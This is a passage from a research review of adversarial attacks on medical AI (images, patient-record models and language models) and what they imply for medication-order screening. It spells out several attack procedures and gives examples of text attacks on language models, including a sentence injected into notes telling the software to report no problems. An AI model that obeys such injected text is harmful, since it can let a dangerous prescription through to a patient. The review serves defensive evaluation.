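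Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems*, varied how closely the attacker's substitute model (the "surrogate") resembled the target. They used two network designs and three tasks: classifying eye photographs, chest X-rays, and microscope images of lymph nodes that might contain cancer. The attacker could not query the target and could change each brightness value by at most 1% of its full range. These changes were almost invisible in the eye and lymph node images and faintly visible in the X-rays.

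The table gives the target model's AUROC, averaged over two attack methods and both network designs. An AUROC of 0 means the model ranks every healthy image above every diseased one.

| Target and surrogate | Eye | Chest | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained target, no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Both pre-trained, same design | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Both pre-trained, different design | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
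| Target without pre-training, no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Neither pre-trained, same design | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Neither pre-trained, same design, different training images | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Neither pre-trained, different design, different and fewer training images | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

Shared pre-training helped the attacker greatly on eye photographs and X-rays, even when the two networks had different designs, but it hindered the attacker on lymph node images. Bortsova and colleagues propose that the more two networks retain from the same pre-training, the more similar their boundaries between healthy and diseased become. The lymph node results fit this explanation, since pre-training had not made those models any more accurate either.

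The attack was weaker when the surrogate model was trained on different images than the target model. The surrogate's images still came from the other half of the same public dataset, so an outsider using images from another hospital might have even less success. Keeping training data private therefore offers some protection, but not against an attacker inside the hospital who can read the data.

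Training a model on little data does not reliably protect it from attack. When the team trained the target models on a tenth of the images, an attack built using a surrogate model of the same design lowered the pre-trained eye model's AUROC from 0.88 to 0.13. The AUROC of the version without pre-training hardly changed, but it started at only 0.61, so there was little performance to lose.

As a control, Bortsova and colleagues took the changes computed by the fast gradient sign method and shuffled them randomly among the pixels. The shuffled changes lowered the eye model's AUROC only from 0.86 to 0.85, while the original changes lowered it to 0.44. The amount of noise was the same in both cases, so the larger drop came from how the noise was arranged.

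These results qualify an earlier claim by Ma and colleagues, based on white-box attacks, that medical image models are easier to attack than models of everyday photographs. In black-box tests, Bortsova and colleagues found that the changes to the images became visible before the attacks became highly effective. *LatAtk*, a later paper on attack methods, notes that Ma and colleagues also found altered medical images easy to detect.

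### Disagreement about how to measure robustness

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, argue that most earlier tests were too simple. They reviewed 16 papers on attacks against chest X-ray models, including the one by Finlayson and colleagues. Every paper used a single dataset, nine tested a single network design, and only five considered an attacker without full access to the model. Ghamizi and colleagues consider full access unrealistic for any particular hospital.

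They also object to assuming that each image has one correct diagnosis. An X-ray can show several diseases at once, and confusing two that often occur together does less harm than confusing two that rarely do. Radiologists disagree about many images, so when a model departs from the recorded label, the label itself may have been doubtful. Pharmacists also disagree when they rate medication orders, and a robustness test for an order screen needs a way to handle the orders they disagree on.

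To allow for images that show several diseases, Ghamizi and colleagues compare the model's k most likely labels with the top k correct labels and report the share that match. With k = 1, a random guess among the 18 labels would match about 5.6% of the time. Under a PGD attack, a model trained on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) scored about 15%, while one trained on another public dataset, CheXpert, scored about 1.4%. They conclude that robustness varies widely with the training data and that the near-total attack success reported in earlier studies is misleading.

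The variation is plausible, but the second conclusion is weaker than it looks. The paper gives no scores on this measure for unaltered images, so we can't tell how much of the error the attack caused. The scores also rose from 3.8% to 8.1% when the attacker could make larger changes. That should be impossible for an attack that finds the worst case, because a larger limit still permits every smaller change. Ghamizi and colleagues acknowledge that 25 steps may have been too few. When they aimed the attack at combinations of diseases that rarely occur together, the NIH model's score dropped from 13.8% to 2.7%. The model probably seemed more robust than it was, in part because the first attack failed to find the damaging changes.

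The chest X-ray study also conflicts with Bortsova and colleagues' findings, for unexplained reasons. In the X-ray study, the attacker's choice of surrogate model made almost no difference. An attack made on the NIH model itself left it with a score of 13.8%, and attacks made on five other models left it with between 15.7% and 15.8%. All six models shared one network design, which may have helped the attacks transfer, but several of the pairs in which Bortsova and colleagues found large differences also shared a design.

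### Newer and larger models

A larger network can be easier to fool than a smaller one. *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* (Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) compared five networks that were about equally accurate on unaltered images. On attacked chest X-rays, a simple five-layer network kept an accuracy of 88.4%, while ResNet-50 fell to 0.8%. On attacked skin images, the figures were 92.6% and 43.6%. These results are for the size of change that produced the largest gap between the best and worst networks on each type of image, so the typical gap is smaller. A buyer could not have predicted the difference from the two networks' accuracy on unaltered X-rays, which was 96.4% and 96.9%.

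Many recent systems use vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and weigh each patch against all the others. It is unclear whether this makes them more robust than older convolutional networks, such as ResNet-50. *Hands-on Evaluation of Visual Transformers for Object Recognition and Detection* (2025) summarises research in which transformers resisted attacks better and were often not fooled by images altered to fool convolutional networks. The advantage shrank when both kinds of network had similar training. *Exploring Adversarial Watermarking in Transformer-Based Models* (2025) reports the reverse for skin disease, where the transformer was the most accurate model on clean images but did worse than two convolutional networks under attack. According to *AMGAA*, a paper on attack methods, transformers may be especially vulnerable to changes concentrated in a few patches. *Extending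 ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) tested a compact medical transformer that held up about as well as its competitors under PGD, but cautions against broad claims of robustness.

Foundation models, large models that developers train once on a huge collection of images and others adapt to many tasks, again raise the problem of shared pre-training. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) describes a single faint noise pattern that an attacker can add to any microscope image of tissue. The researchers adjusted the pattern to make the model's internal description of the altered image differ as much as possible from its description of the original. The pattern also degraded foundation models that were not used to make it. If several hospitals build their cancer classifiers on the same foundation model, an attacker may need only one pattern for all of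 them.

General-purpose models that read both images and text are vulnerable too. *When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) used freely available models to make altered scans and tested them on six others, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attack worked to some extent on all six, though less well on models designed to reason before answering. A language model scored the results, and some figures in the paper's text and tables are inconsistent, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single number.

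Ordinary image faults can also greatly reduce a model's performance. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) tested 40 kinds of image degradation, none designed to fool a particular model. On questions about medical images, specialised medical models lost less than 20% of their performance, while Gemini-2.5-flash lost 54%. The general-purpose models were more accurate at this task overall, so a more accurate model isn't always more stable.

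### What carries over to medication orders

The biggest difference between medical images and medication orders is the number of values an attacker can change. Bortsova and colleagues scaled their X-rays to 256 by 256 pixels, which gives 65,536 brightness values, and a colour photograph of the eye at 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432. A medication order has a drug, a dose, a route and a frequency, which are too few values for tiny changes to add up.

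Changes to a medication order are also hard to hide. Raising a pixel's brightness by 1% leaves the picture looking the same, but raising a 5 mg dose by 1% gives 5.05 mg, which no tablet contains and any pharmacist would question. A change to the drug or route is just as easy to notice and, unlike a faint change to a photograph, often changes the correct answer.

Having few fields makes an order screen easier to test. If each of the four fields has ten plausible values, there are 36 ways to change one field and 486 ways to change two, so a tester can try all 522 and know the worst result for certain. For an X-ray in which each pixel's value can only rise, fall or stay the same, the number of combinations has more than 31,000 digits, so researchers have to rely on searches such as PGD. Even with the 4,329 products on the drug list used by the screen at CHU Sainte-Justine, a computer can check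 all of the roughly 9.4 million ways to add or remove two, although most would make no clinical sense.

Some lessons from images apply to orders. Good results on ordinary data are weak evidence of robustness, as the comparison between ResNet-50 and the five-layer network shows, so an order screen needs its own test with altered inputs. That test should include a control like the shuffled noise, to separate errors that any change would cause from those that only a chosen change would cause. Shared components may also matter, since a screen trained on one hospital's private orders should be harder for an outsider to imitate than one built on a widely available language model. None of these image studies tested an order screen, so the size of that advantage is unknown.

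Medication screens are most comparable to image classifiers when they use data from the patient's record as well as the order. A record may hold hundreds of laboratory results and vital signs, and a clinician is unlikely to notice slight changes to many of them. Diagnosis codes are discrete, like the fields of an order, but a long-term patient can have dozens of them, and a pharmacist checking one prescription may not read them all.

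## Can a few changed codes or lab values flip a prediction from a patient record?

Changing a few codes or lab values can flip a prediction in many cases. Researchers have reversed predictions of death, heart failure and kidney injury by changing part of a patient's record, sometimes as little as 3% of it. These are the attack experiments closest to order screening, because the models use the same structured data (laboratory results, diagnosis codes and drug lists) as many order screens. But the results are harder to interpret than those for images, because a change to a record can also change the correct prediction.

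### Changing laboratory values

Sun and colleagues attacked a model that predicts deaths in hospital. They used 37,559 records from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. Each record has 19 measurements (six vital signs and 13 laboratory tests) for each of 48 hours. The team rescaled every measurement so that its lowest value in the data became 0 and its highest became 1.

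The model was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes the hours in order and carries forward a summary of the earlier ones. Its AUROC was 0.91. It identified 81% of the patients who died, but only 41% of the patients it predicted would die did.

To make the model predict death for a patient who survived, the attack looks for the changes δ that minimise

max( z_alive(X + δ) − z_dead(X + δ), −κ ) + λ · ‖δ‖₁

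X is the record, and z_alive and z_dead are the network's raw scores for the two outcomes. The first term is positive while z_alive is higher than z_dead. With κ = 0, the usual setting, it falls to zero once z_dead is higher, and widening the gap doesn't reduce it further. The second term is the sum of all absolute changes multiplied by λ, which sets how heavily each change is penalised.

1. Start from the original record.
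2. Move every value slightly in the direction that lowers the first term.
3. Shrink every change by λ, and cancel any change smaller than λ. This step is called soft-thresholding.
4. Stop if the prediction has flipped. Otherwise, repeat from the second step.

With λ = 0.01, soft-thresholding cancels a change of 0.006 and reduces a change of −0.03 to −0.02. Only values that strongly affect the prediction stay changed. (The formula printed in the paper shrinks the record's values themselves, but the text describes shrinking the changes, which is what keeps most of the record intact.)

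The team ran the attack with several values of λ and kept the version of each record with the lowest √(m² + 2p²), where m is the largest change and p is the share of values changed. Changing 3% of the values by up to 0.15 gives a score of 0.16, while changing half of them by up to 0.02 gives 0.71, so this measure strongly favours changing few values.

Changing about 3% of a patient's values (some 27 of 912), each by less than 0.15 of its range, could flip more than half of the model's correct "alive" predictions to "deceased". Flipping predictions from "deceased" to "alive" was harder. That direction matters more for an order screen, because a missed warning is usually more dangerous than a false one. The attack was also white-box, meaning it relied on access to the model's internals.

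Sun and colleagues designed the attack to find the measurements where an error would do the most damage. To score each measurement, they multiplied the largest change the attack made to it by the share of patients in whom the attack changed it, and summed the results over the 48 hours. Sodium scored highest when the attack flipped predictions to "deceased", and creatinine scored highest when it flipped them to "alive". Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood, and many dosing rules depend on it. The attack mostly changed recent readings.

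Some of the altered records probably no longer describe the same patients, because Sun and colleagues set no strict plausibility constraints. Suppose creatinine readings in the data run from 0.2 to 2.7 mg/dL. A change of 15% of that range would be 0.375 mg/dL, and doctors diagnose acute kidney injury after a rise of 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours. A change within the reported limit could therefore make the record describe a patient with a new disease.

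Other changes may produce a combination of lab values that no patient could have. The acidity of blood (pH) depends on its bicarbonate and carbon dioxide pressure. With bicarbonate at 24 mmol/L and a pressure of 40 mmHg, the pH is about 7.40. If the pressure rises to 46 mmHg and bicarbonate stays the same, the pH must fall to about 7.34. But carbon dioxide pressure and bicarbonate ranked second and third for flips to "deceased", while pH ranked twelfth, so the attack probably often changed carbon dioxide pressure and bicarbonate without adjusting pH to match.

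The attack also altered the network's input table, which differs from the hospital's record. Sun and colleagues had filled gaps with the patient's average, replaced outliers with an earlier reading and padded short stays to 48 hours (the median stay had 32 hours of data). Some of the table's 912 entries were therefore never measured, and someone who could edit only the EHR might be unable to reproduce the altered table.

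### Changing diagnosis codes

With codes, the attacker has to decide which ones to add, remove or swap.

*Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data* (2019) introduced a method for attacking models that use records spanning many visits. It combines a saliency map, which estimates how strongly each entry affects the prediction, with the model's attention mechanism, which weights each part of the record. The method is designed to change as few entries as possible and to avoid noticeable changes. It reduced the attacked models' area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) from 0.50 to 0.08.

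Watson and Al Moubayed repeated the attack in *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*, while building a detector for altered records. They attacked RETAIN, a network that gives more weight to recent visits. Its accuracy fell from 81% to 43% when predicting deaths in MIMIC-III, and from 73% to 44% when predicting high blood pressure in a second dataset. They describe the original result as a fall in accuracy from 50% to 8%, but those figures are AUPR (area under the precision-recall curve), so the sizes of the two effects are not comparable. Their experiment confirms that the attack works for a second team and on other data.

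These attacks use the model's internals. In *MedAttacker*, Ye, Luo and colleagues (2021) developed a five-step black-box attack that only submits records and reads the scores. They tested it on models that predicted heart failure, kidney disease or dementia, using insurance claims from patients with about 40 visits each and four or five diagnosis codes per visit.

1. Choose a visit, favouring those that change the score most when added to the visits before them.
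2. Choose a code within that visit, favouring those whose removal changes the score most.
3. Try up to ten other codes from the same diagnostic category and keep the one that moves the score furthest.
4. Repeat until the prediction flips or the record has five changes.
5. Start again, choosing more often the visits and codes that worked well before. This is reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards.

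The table shows the share of test patients whose prediction flipped from right to wrong after at most five changes within 20 visits.

| Model attacked | Heart failure | Kidney disease | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiTANet | 23.1% | 21.9% | 26.8% |
| RETAIN | 9.0% | 8.8% | 14.7% |
| SAnD | 3.5% | 12.9% | 4.4% |
| Average | 11.8% | 14.6% | 15.3% |
| Average with random changes | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

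Random changes flipped very few predictions, so the effect depended mostly on which codes were changed, as with the shuffled noise in the image experiments. The percentages somewhat understate the risk because Ye and colleagues divided by all test patients, including those the model had already misclassified. Allowing 15 changes raised the rate of flipped predictions for HiTANet on heart failure from 23.1% to 30.5%.

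These rates are much lower than those for images, but they are not upper limits. On RETAIN, the earlier white-box attack succeeded more often than MedAttacker for patients with heart failure (12.3%) and kidney disease (10.9%), but less often for those with dementia (11.4%, versus 14.7% for MedAttacker). An attacker with full access to the model can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the white-box method must have missed damaging changes. Stronger attacks may therefore exist for all of these models.

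Ye and colleagues recommend transformers for such models because SAnD, a transformer, held up best on heart failure and dementia. The evidence for this advice is thin, however, because SAnD did worse than RETAIN on kidney disease.

One case shows how hard it is to say whether a record still describes the same patient after substitutions. HiTANet gave a patient a heart failure score of 0.70. Three substitutions lowered the score to 0.33 and made the prediction negative. Chronic airway obstruction became a form of chronic bronchitis, which is a close match. Lower back pain became a neck disorder. At the second visit, alcohol abuse became alcohol dependence in remission, although the third and fourth visits still recorded alcohol abuse.

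The patient's risk of heart failure is probably about the same, so HiTANet seems to have made a real mistake. The same changes could matter more for an order screen. A screen that checks a sedative order should treat a patient who is drinking heavily differently from one who has stopped. Whether two records describe "the same patient" depends on the model's task.

### Adding, removing and replacing drugs

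*SurvAttack* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues, 2024) came closest to order data because its black-box attack changes drug codes as well as diagnoses. The attack can add, remove or replace codes. It targets survival models, which estimate how long a patient will go without some event, in this case acute kidney injury. The data covered 77,809 patients at a university medical centre, with an average of 66 codes each.

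The attack finds plausible codes using two standard classifications that group related codes together, ICD-9 for diagnoses and ATC for drugs. For each code in the record, it looks up the other codes in the same group and keeps those that appear in more than 75% of the cases where the original code appears. This threshold excludes pairs such as type 1 and type 2 diabetes, which are neighbours in the classification but almost never occur in the same patient.

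The attack then gives each possible change a score,

h = ΔF · exp(λs)

where ΔF is the change in the predicted time and s is the similarity between the original and altered records. Here λ sets how much similarity counts. To measure similarity, a separate network compresses each record into a list of numbers, E for the original and E* for the altered version:

s = (E · E*) / (‖E‖ ‖E*‖)

A value of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. The attack makes the highest-scoring changes first and keeps those that push the prediction in the intended direction. It stops when it reaches its target or when any further change would bring the similarity below 0.90. An attack on one patient took about 18 seconds on average.

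The main measure of success is the concordance index (c-index), the share of comparable pairs of patients that the model ranks in the right order. A c-index of 0.5 is equivalent to chance, and 0 means that the model ranks every pair in the wrong order.

| Model | All patients: no attack | Random changes | SurvAttack | Only patients with kidney injury: no attack | SurvAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
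| CoxCC | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| DeepSurv | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| N-MTLR | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| DeepHit | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

(For N-MTLR and DeepHit, the paper's columns seem to be in a different order from their headings. The figures above follow the order that fits the unattacked scores and the drop quoted in the paper's text.)

The average error in the predicted time also grew, for example from 1.83 to 3.93 for CoxCC. DeepSurv had the largest fall in the c-index. The paper describes this as a reduction of about 64%, but the drop was 64 percentage points, or 92% of the original value.

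The near-total reversal depends on information that an attacker is unlikely to have. The attack shortened the predicted time for patients with no recorded kidney injury and lengthened it for those who developed one, so the attacker would need to know who would fall ill. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use doctors' early judgement instead, but that would be less accurate. The attack also targeted all 3,549 patients in the test set. When only patients who developed kidney injury were compared, the models ranked them little better than chance before the attack and only moderately worse than chance after it.

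The drug classes that the attack added most often were:

- combinations of opioids with other painkillers (in 9.0% of attacks)
- enzymes (8.7%)
- prostaglandins (6.4%)
- vitamin B1 (4.7%)
- protease inhibitors (4.5%).

SurvAttack most often removed electrolyte solutions (3.8%) and heparin (2.8%), and most often replaced other intravenous solutions (3.3%). About three quarters of the drug codes it added or removed were in the patient's last visit. If order screens also depend most on recent entries, changes to new orders would have the greatest effect, but SurvAttack did not test an order screen.

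Despite the similarity rule, some of the altered records clearly describe different patients. The attacks added a heart attack more often than any other diagnosis, in 12.4% of cases. The paper cites evidence that a heart attack makes acute kidney injury 2.6 times as likely, so a model that predicts an earlier injury after this addition is responding correctly.

In the paper's worked example, the attack made 11 changes to a record with 44 codes, removing two, replacing four and adding five. The predicted time fell from 6.0 to 4.3, further from the true value of 6.9. The similarity score was still 0.96. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues measured similarity with a network they had originally trained to predict survival, so it may overlook differences that matter for other purposes.

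One of the replacements swapped a barbiturate for a benzodiazepine. Both are sedatives, and the swap may make little difference to the risk of kidney injury, but it matters a lot to an order screen because the two classes have different interactions and overdose risks. Adding a related drug can matter too, because two drugs from the same group may be a duplicate prescription, which order screens are supposed to catch.

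### What makes an altered record plausible

Studies of attacks on tables of data rarely check whether the attack leaves the correct answer unchanged. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 such studies, many on network security or finance, in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*. The table lists the requirements they looked for, with clinical examples added.

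| Requirement | Clinical example | Studies that addressed it |
|---|---|---|
| Fields that cannot change stay the same | Date of birth, blood group | 33 |
| Each value has a valid form and range | The diagnosis code exists | 38 |
| Related fields agree | pH fits bicarbonate and carbon dioxide | 28 |
| The record looks realistic to an expert | Creatinine fits the recent trend | 11 |
| The correct answer stays the same | No new disease that justifies the new prediction | 6 |

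Only 13 studies covered all of the first three. These are the easiest to automate because software can check a range or an equation. The last two need medical judgement, and counting the changed values can't replace it. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant whose status changes from "employed" to "unemployed". Only one value differs, but the bank would be right to refuse the loan.

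Kireev and colleagues, whose work the review discusses, reject the last requirement. They argue that a threat is real whenever an attacker gets the desired result with a record that could exist, even if the correct answer changes. This view is reasonable for a hospital, because a patient can be harmed either way. But anyone studying whether the model itself is making errors has to keep the requirement, or they will count correct responses to false data as errors.

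In the review, Gressel and colleagues also recommend that testers judge plausibility on the original data, before software converts them into the model's inputs. For an order screen, that means the chart a pharmacist would see. The filled-in hours in Sun and colleagues' data show why this matters.

Newer attacks build such rules into the search. *CaFA* (2025) describes an attack that follows database constraints, which are rules about which values cannot occur together. Attacks without these constraints more often produced impossible records, so their raw success rates exaggerate the danger. But the *CaFA* attack still consistently found valid records that fooled the model on difficult data, including a bank dataset, so these constraints do not make a model safe.

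It is unclear how well this would work for hospital data. According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, CaFA extracts its rules from data automatically, and medical rules may be harder to extract than banking rules. Another approach is to train a generative model on real records and hope that it learns the rules by itself. The review cites a study in which up to 99% of the records generated this way broke at least one rule.

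### The same order with a changed record

Someone can also defeat an order screen without touching the order. Consider an invented drug with a usual dose of 100 mg twice a day. The kidneys remove it from the body, so a patient with a creatinine clearance below 30 mL/min should get no more than 50 mg twice a day. The only exception is a patient with a new blood clot, who may have the full dose. The screen estimates clearance with the Cockcroft–Gault formula, which for men is

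clearance = (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine)

The patient is an 80-year-old man who weighs 54 kg, has a creatinine of 2.0 mg/dL and has no clot. His clearance is 22.5 mL/min. A doctor has ordered 100 mg twice a day, which is double the safe limit.

| What the record shows | Estimated clearance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The correct values | 22.5 | Warning |
| Creatinine of 1.4 instead of 2.0 | 32.1 | No warning |
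| Weight of 119 kg, because someone entered pounds as kilograms | 49.6 | No warning |
| A diagnosis code for a new clot that he does not have | 22.5 | No warning |

Every row has the same order for the same man. The dose is usual for this drug, so a screen that compares doses with past orders would pass it even if the record were correct. The profile model at CHU Sainte-Justine would not help either, because it does not use doses or laboratory results.

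The rule works correctly in all four rows. Each false record describes a different man, for whom the dose would be acceptable. Adversarial training could not solve this problem, because "no warning" is the right answer for those records. The screen could detect the error only by comparing the value with another source, such as last week's creatinine, an earlier weight or the doctor's notes.

Very small changes can also flip the result, but only near the limit. If the man's creatinine were 1.55, his clearance would be 29.0 and the screen would warn. If it were 1.50, his clearance would be 30.0 and the screen would not warn. The patient and his risk are practically the same in both records, so this flip does little harm by itself.

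A classifier that reads the whole record can also fail because of an irrelevant change. Suppose the man's creatinine, weight and diagnoses are all correct, but his sodium reading changes by an amount that has no bearing on this drug. If the warning disappears, the model has made an error. Nobody can rule this out by reading the classifier's rules, as they could with the formula above, because the classifier learned those rules from past orders.

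## What can misleading text do to a language model that checks prescriptions?

Misleading text can make a language model overlook a dangerous order, object to a safe one or recommend a harmful drug. In one experiment, added text led commercial models to recommend an unsafe treatment in 94% of attempts. But most studies test models that answer examination questions or advise patients. Screening orders is a different task, so the failure rate could be much lower or higher.

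Text can mislead a model in three ways. In the earlier example, a doctor ordered a dose too high for an 80-year-old man with weak kidneys. If a language model checks that order against his notes, someone might misspell "kidney disease" in the notes, which changes the wording but not the meaning. Someone might falsely write that he has a new blood clot, which would justify the higher dose. Or someone might add an injected instruction, such as a sentence telling the software to report no problems.

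Misspellings and injected instructions do not change the correct answer, so a model that changes its answer has made an error. A model's response to false content is harder to judge, because the dose may be right for the patient the notes describe. Unlike fine-tuning attacks, none of these attacks alters the model's parameters.

### Misspelled words

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems for ICD-9 Code Assignment*, Raja and Tuwani (2020) tested a white-box attack that uses misspellings to target a network that codes discharge summaries, the reports doctors write when a patient leaves hospital. The network assigns diagnosis and procedure codes to each summary, choosing from the 50 most common. The summaries came from MIMIC-III and averaged about 1,400 words.

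1. Compute the gradient of the loss for each word.
2. Choose the word with the largest gradient.
3. List the plausible misspellings of that word: a letter added or deleted, two letters swapped, or a letter replaced by its neighbour on the keyboard.
4. Keep the misspelling that does the most damage, then repeat with another word.

The table shows the share of the network's five highest-ranked codes that were correct, averaged over 1,725 summaries.

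| Words misspelled | Words chosen by gradient | Words chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 62% |
| 10 | 54.9% | 59.2% |
| 20 | 46.2% | 57.4% |
| 30 | 37.7% | 56.7% |

Thirty misspellings, about 2% of an average summary, cut the number of correct codes in the top five from about three to about two. Misspelling randomly chosen words did roughly a fifth as much damage. Even this smaller figure may overstate the effect of ordinary typing errors, because the attack still used the most damaging misspelling of each word.

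The network was fragile partly because of its fixed vocabulary. It treated every word that appeared fewer than three times in the training summaries as the same unknown word, so misspelling "tracheostomy" had nearly the same effect as deleting it. In one summary, ten misspellings in words such as "tracheostomy" and "pneumothorax" reduced the number of correct codes among the network's top five from four to one.

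Current language models split an unfamiliar word into fragments, so a misspelling should remove less information, but Raja and Tuwani expected typing errors to disrupt these models too. *Improving the robustness and accuracy of biomedical language models through adversarial training* (2021) supports their expectation, reporting that models trained on biomedical and clinical text were not resilient to several kinds of altered text. Those models were far smaller than the ones hospitals would use today.

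Misspellings could also affect a screen that doesn't process text. The Seoul anticoagulant screen relies on diagnosis codes, so it might apply the wrong dose limit if software had assigned a patient's codes from a misspelled discharge summary. This would usually happen at the patient's next admission, because the summary isn't available until the current stay ends.

### Other names for drugs and diseases

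Xian, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing biomedical knowledge robustness in large language models by query-efficient sampling attacks*, replaced a single drug or disease name in the wrong options of multiple-choice medical questions, so the correct answer stayed the same. In a question about chest pain, for example, they replaced the heart drug metoprolol in one wrong option with N-acetylglucosamine, a supplement. The model then switched from the correct answer to a different wrong option that the attack had not changed. A standard explanation method also marked different words as most important after the switch, so the explanation would not have exposed the error.

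Attacks that replaced a single drug name succeeded in 10% to 20% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions, when they chose the replacement by its similarity to the correct answer, and in 7% to 16% when they chose it at random. With eight attempts per question, the best attacks on drug names succeeded in 25% to 48% of cases.

Random names therefore produced most of the attack's effect, whereas random changes to diagnosis codes flipped only about 1% of predictions in the MedAttacker experiments. This suggests that the models were generally unstable and that the attack exploited few specific weaknesses. The models' accuracy was also low before the attack, ranging from 26% to 62%, while guessing among four options gives 25%.

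Replacing a drug's generic name with a brand name should not change the answer to a question, because Advil and ibuprofen are the same drug. In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) made this swap in 726 examination questions. Two physicians removed any question in which the swap introduced an error or an ambiguity. Accuracy fell by 4% on average and by up to 10%. The accuracy of Llama-3-70B, one of the larger models, fell from 76.6% to 69.7%, while commercial models generally lost less.

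The larger models could match brand names to generic names more than 97% of the time when asked to do only that, but they did not reliably use this knowledge in a longer question. *When helpfulness backfires*, a 2025 study that used 550 of the same name pairs, similarly found that models often complied with illogical requests about drugs even when they had the knowledge to recognise the flaw.

The drop in accuracy is better established than its cause. Gallifant and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised the examination questions. In a large public collection of training text, they found overlaps with 99% of the test questions from one source, MedQA, and 34% of those from the other, MedMCQA. But accuracy fell further on MedMCQA, which had much less overlap. A memorised question may still be recognisable after one name changes, but memorisation would then have protected the models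 against the swap.

The same loss could occur in an order screen without any attacker, because one hospital may order by brand name and another by generic name. Software can convert the drug name in a structured order to a standard form before the model receives it. Names in free text, such as a list of medicines that a patient's relative dictated, are harder to convert.

### False details in the notes

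A clearly written note can still contain false information. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested how six language models handled such notes, using 300 invented patient cases that physicians had checked. Each case contained one fabricated detail: a laboratory test, a physical or radiological sign, or a medical condition. The models produced 5,400 answers, and the team counted an answer as a failure if it elaborated on the fabricated detail, for instance by explaining what an imaginary test result meant.

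Failure rates ranged from 50% to 82%. A cautionary instruction lowered the average from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and setting it to zero made no significant difference, so randomness did not fully explain the failures. According to Medical Economics (2025), the model that failed most often was a distilled version of DeepSeek, and the cautionary instruction was a single line.

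For an order screen, how often the model elaborates on invented details matters less than whether its decision changes. A model might describe an imaginary blood test at length and still flag the right order. Allaf and Ozcan (2026) tested five models on orthodontic questions, 45 of which named something that does not exist. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, they similarly argue that a raw count of unsupported statements gives an invented citation the same weight as an invented treatment protocol, although a clinician would act on them very differently.

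These tests also use invented diseases, which a model can in principle identify as false because it has been trained on a great deal of medical text. Better medical knowledge would help with this, but it would not let the model detect that a note gives a patient's creatinine as 1.4 mg/dL when it was really 2.0, since both values are common.

The preprint *Drug or Pokémon?* (Henry, Smith and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to medication safety by studying whether language models can tell fabricated medications from real ones. A fabricated name would rarely get into an order, because ordering software normally offers a list of products. It could more easily enter the screening process through a free-text medication history.

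Models may be especially likely to accept false advice when it appears in a formal note. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* describes a study from Mount Sinai in New York, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, that tested 20 models with more than three million queries. The study compared false claims from social media with fabricated recommendations inserted in hospital discharge notes. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that more than half of the models accepted at least some of the recommendations written in clinical style, such as drinking cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus. Several models also endorsed social-media claims that certain foods are equivalent to prescription anticoagulants. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT Health shows inconsistent safety safeguards in high-risk medical scenarios* gives an overall acceptance rate of 32%, apparently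 for the same study, though it counts nine models rather than 20.

This finding is awkward for order screening because formal notes are the main reason to use a language model. A screen that ignored them would avoid the false advice but also miss useful information, such as a rash the patient had last week.

### Missing data and pressure to act

Sometimes the text contains no false medical fact but pushes the model to decide without the facts it needs. *Adversarial Pressure and Metacognitive Control Failure in Clinical LLMs* (2026), a preprint from April 2026, tested this with 60 cases based on pharmacy practice. The cases covered three areas:

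- drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm by lengthening the QT interval, a measurement on an electrocardiogram
- doses of anticoagulants
- the dispensing of controlled drugs.

Every case lacked information needed for a safe decision, so the correct response was always to defer. Each also contained one of five kinds of pressure, such as a physician's authority, a claim of urgency or a statement that the usual protocol did not apply.

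| Model | Deferred correctly | Unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.7% | 8.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 70.0% | 11.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 55.0% | 41.7% |

Gemma-2's unsafe rate was highest under pressure from authority (58.3%), followed by urgency (50%). These percentages imply 12 cases for each kind of pressure, so the difference is seven failures against six, which is too small for the ranking to mean much.

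The benchmark also rewards caution without measuring its drawbacks. A program that deferred every order would score 100%, even though no pharmacist would use it. Showing that pressure caused the failures would require testing the models on the same incomplete cases without the pressure, and the preprint's summary reports no such comparison. The results do show that small models can differ widely on the same cases, and that GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive commercial model, took no unsafe action in any of them.

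### How data can act as instructions

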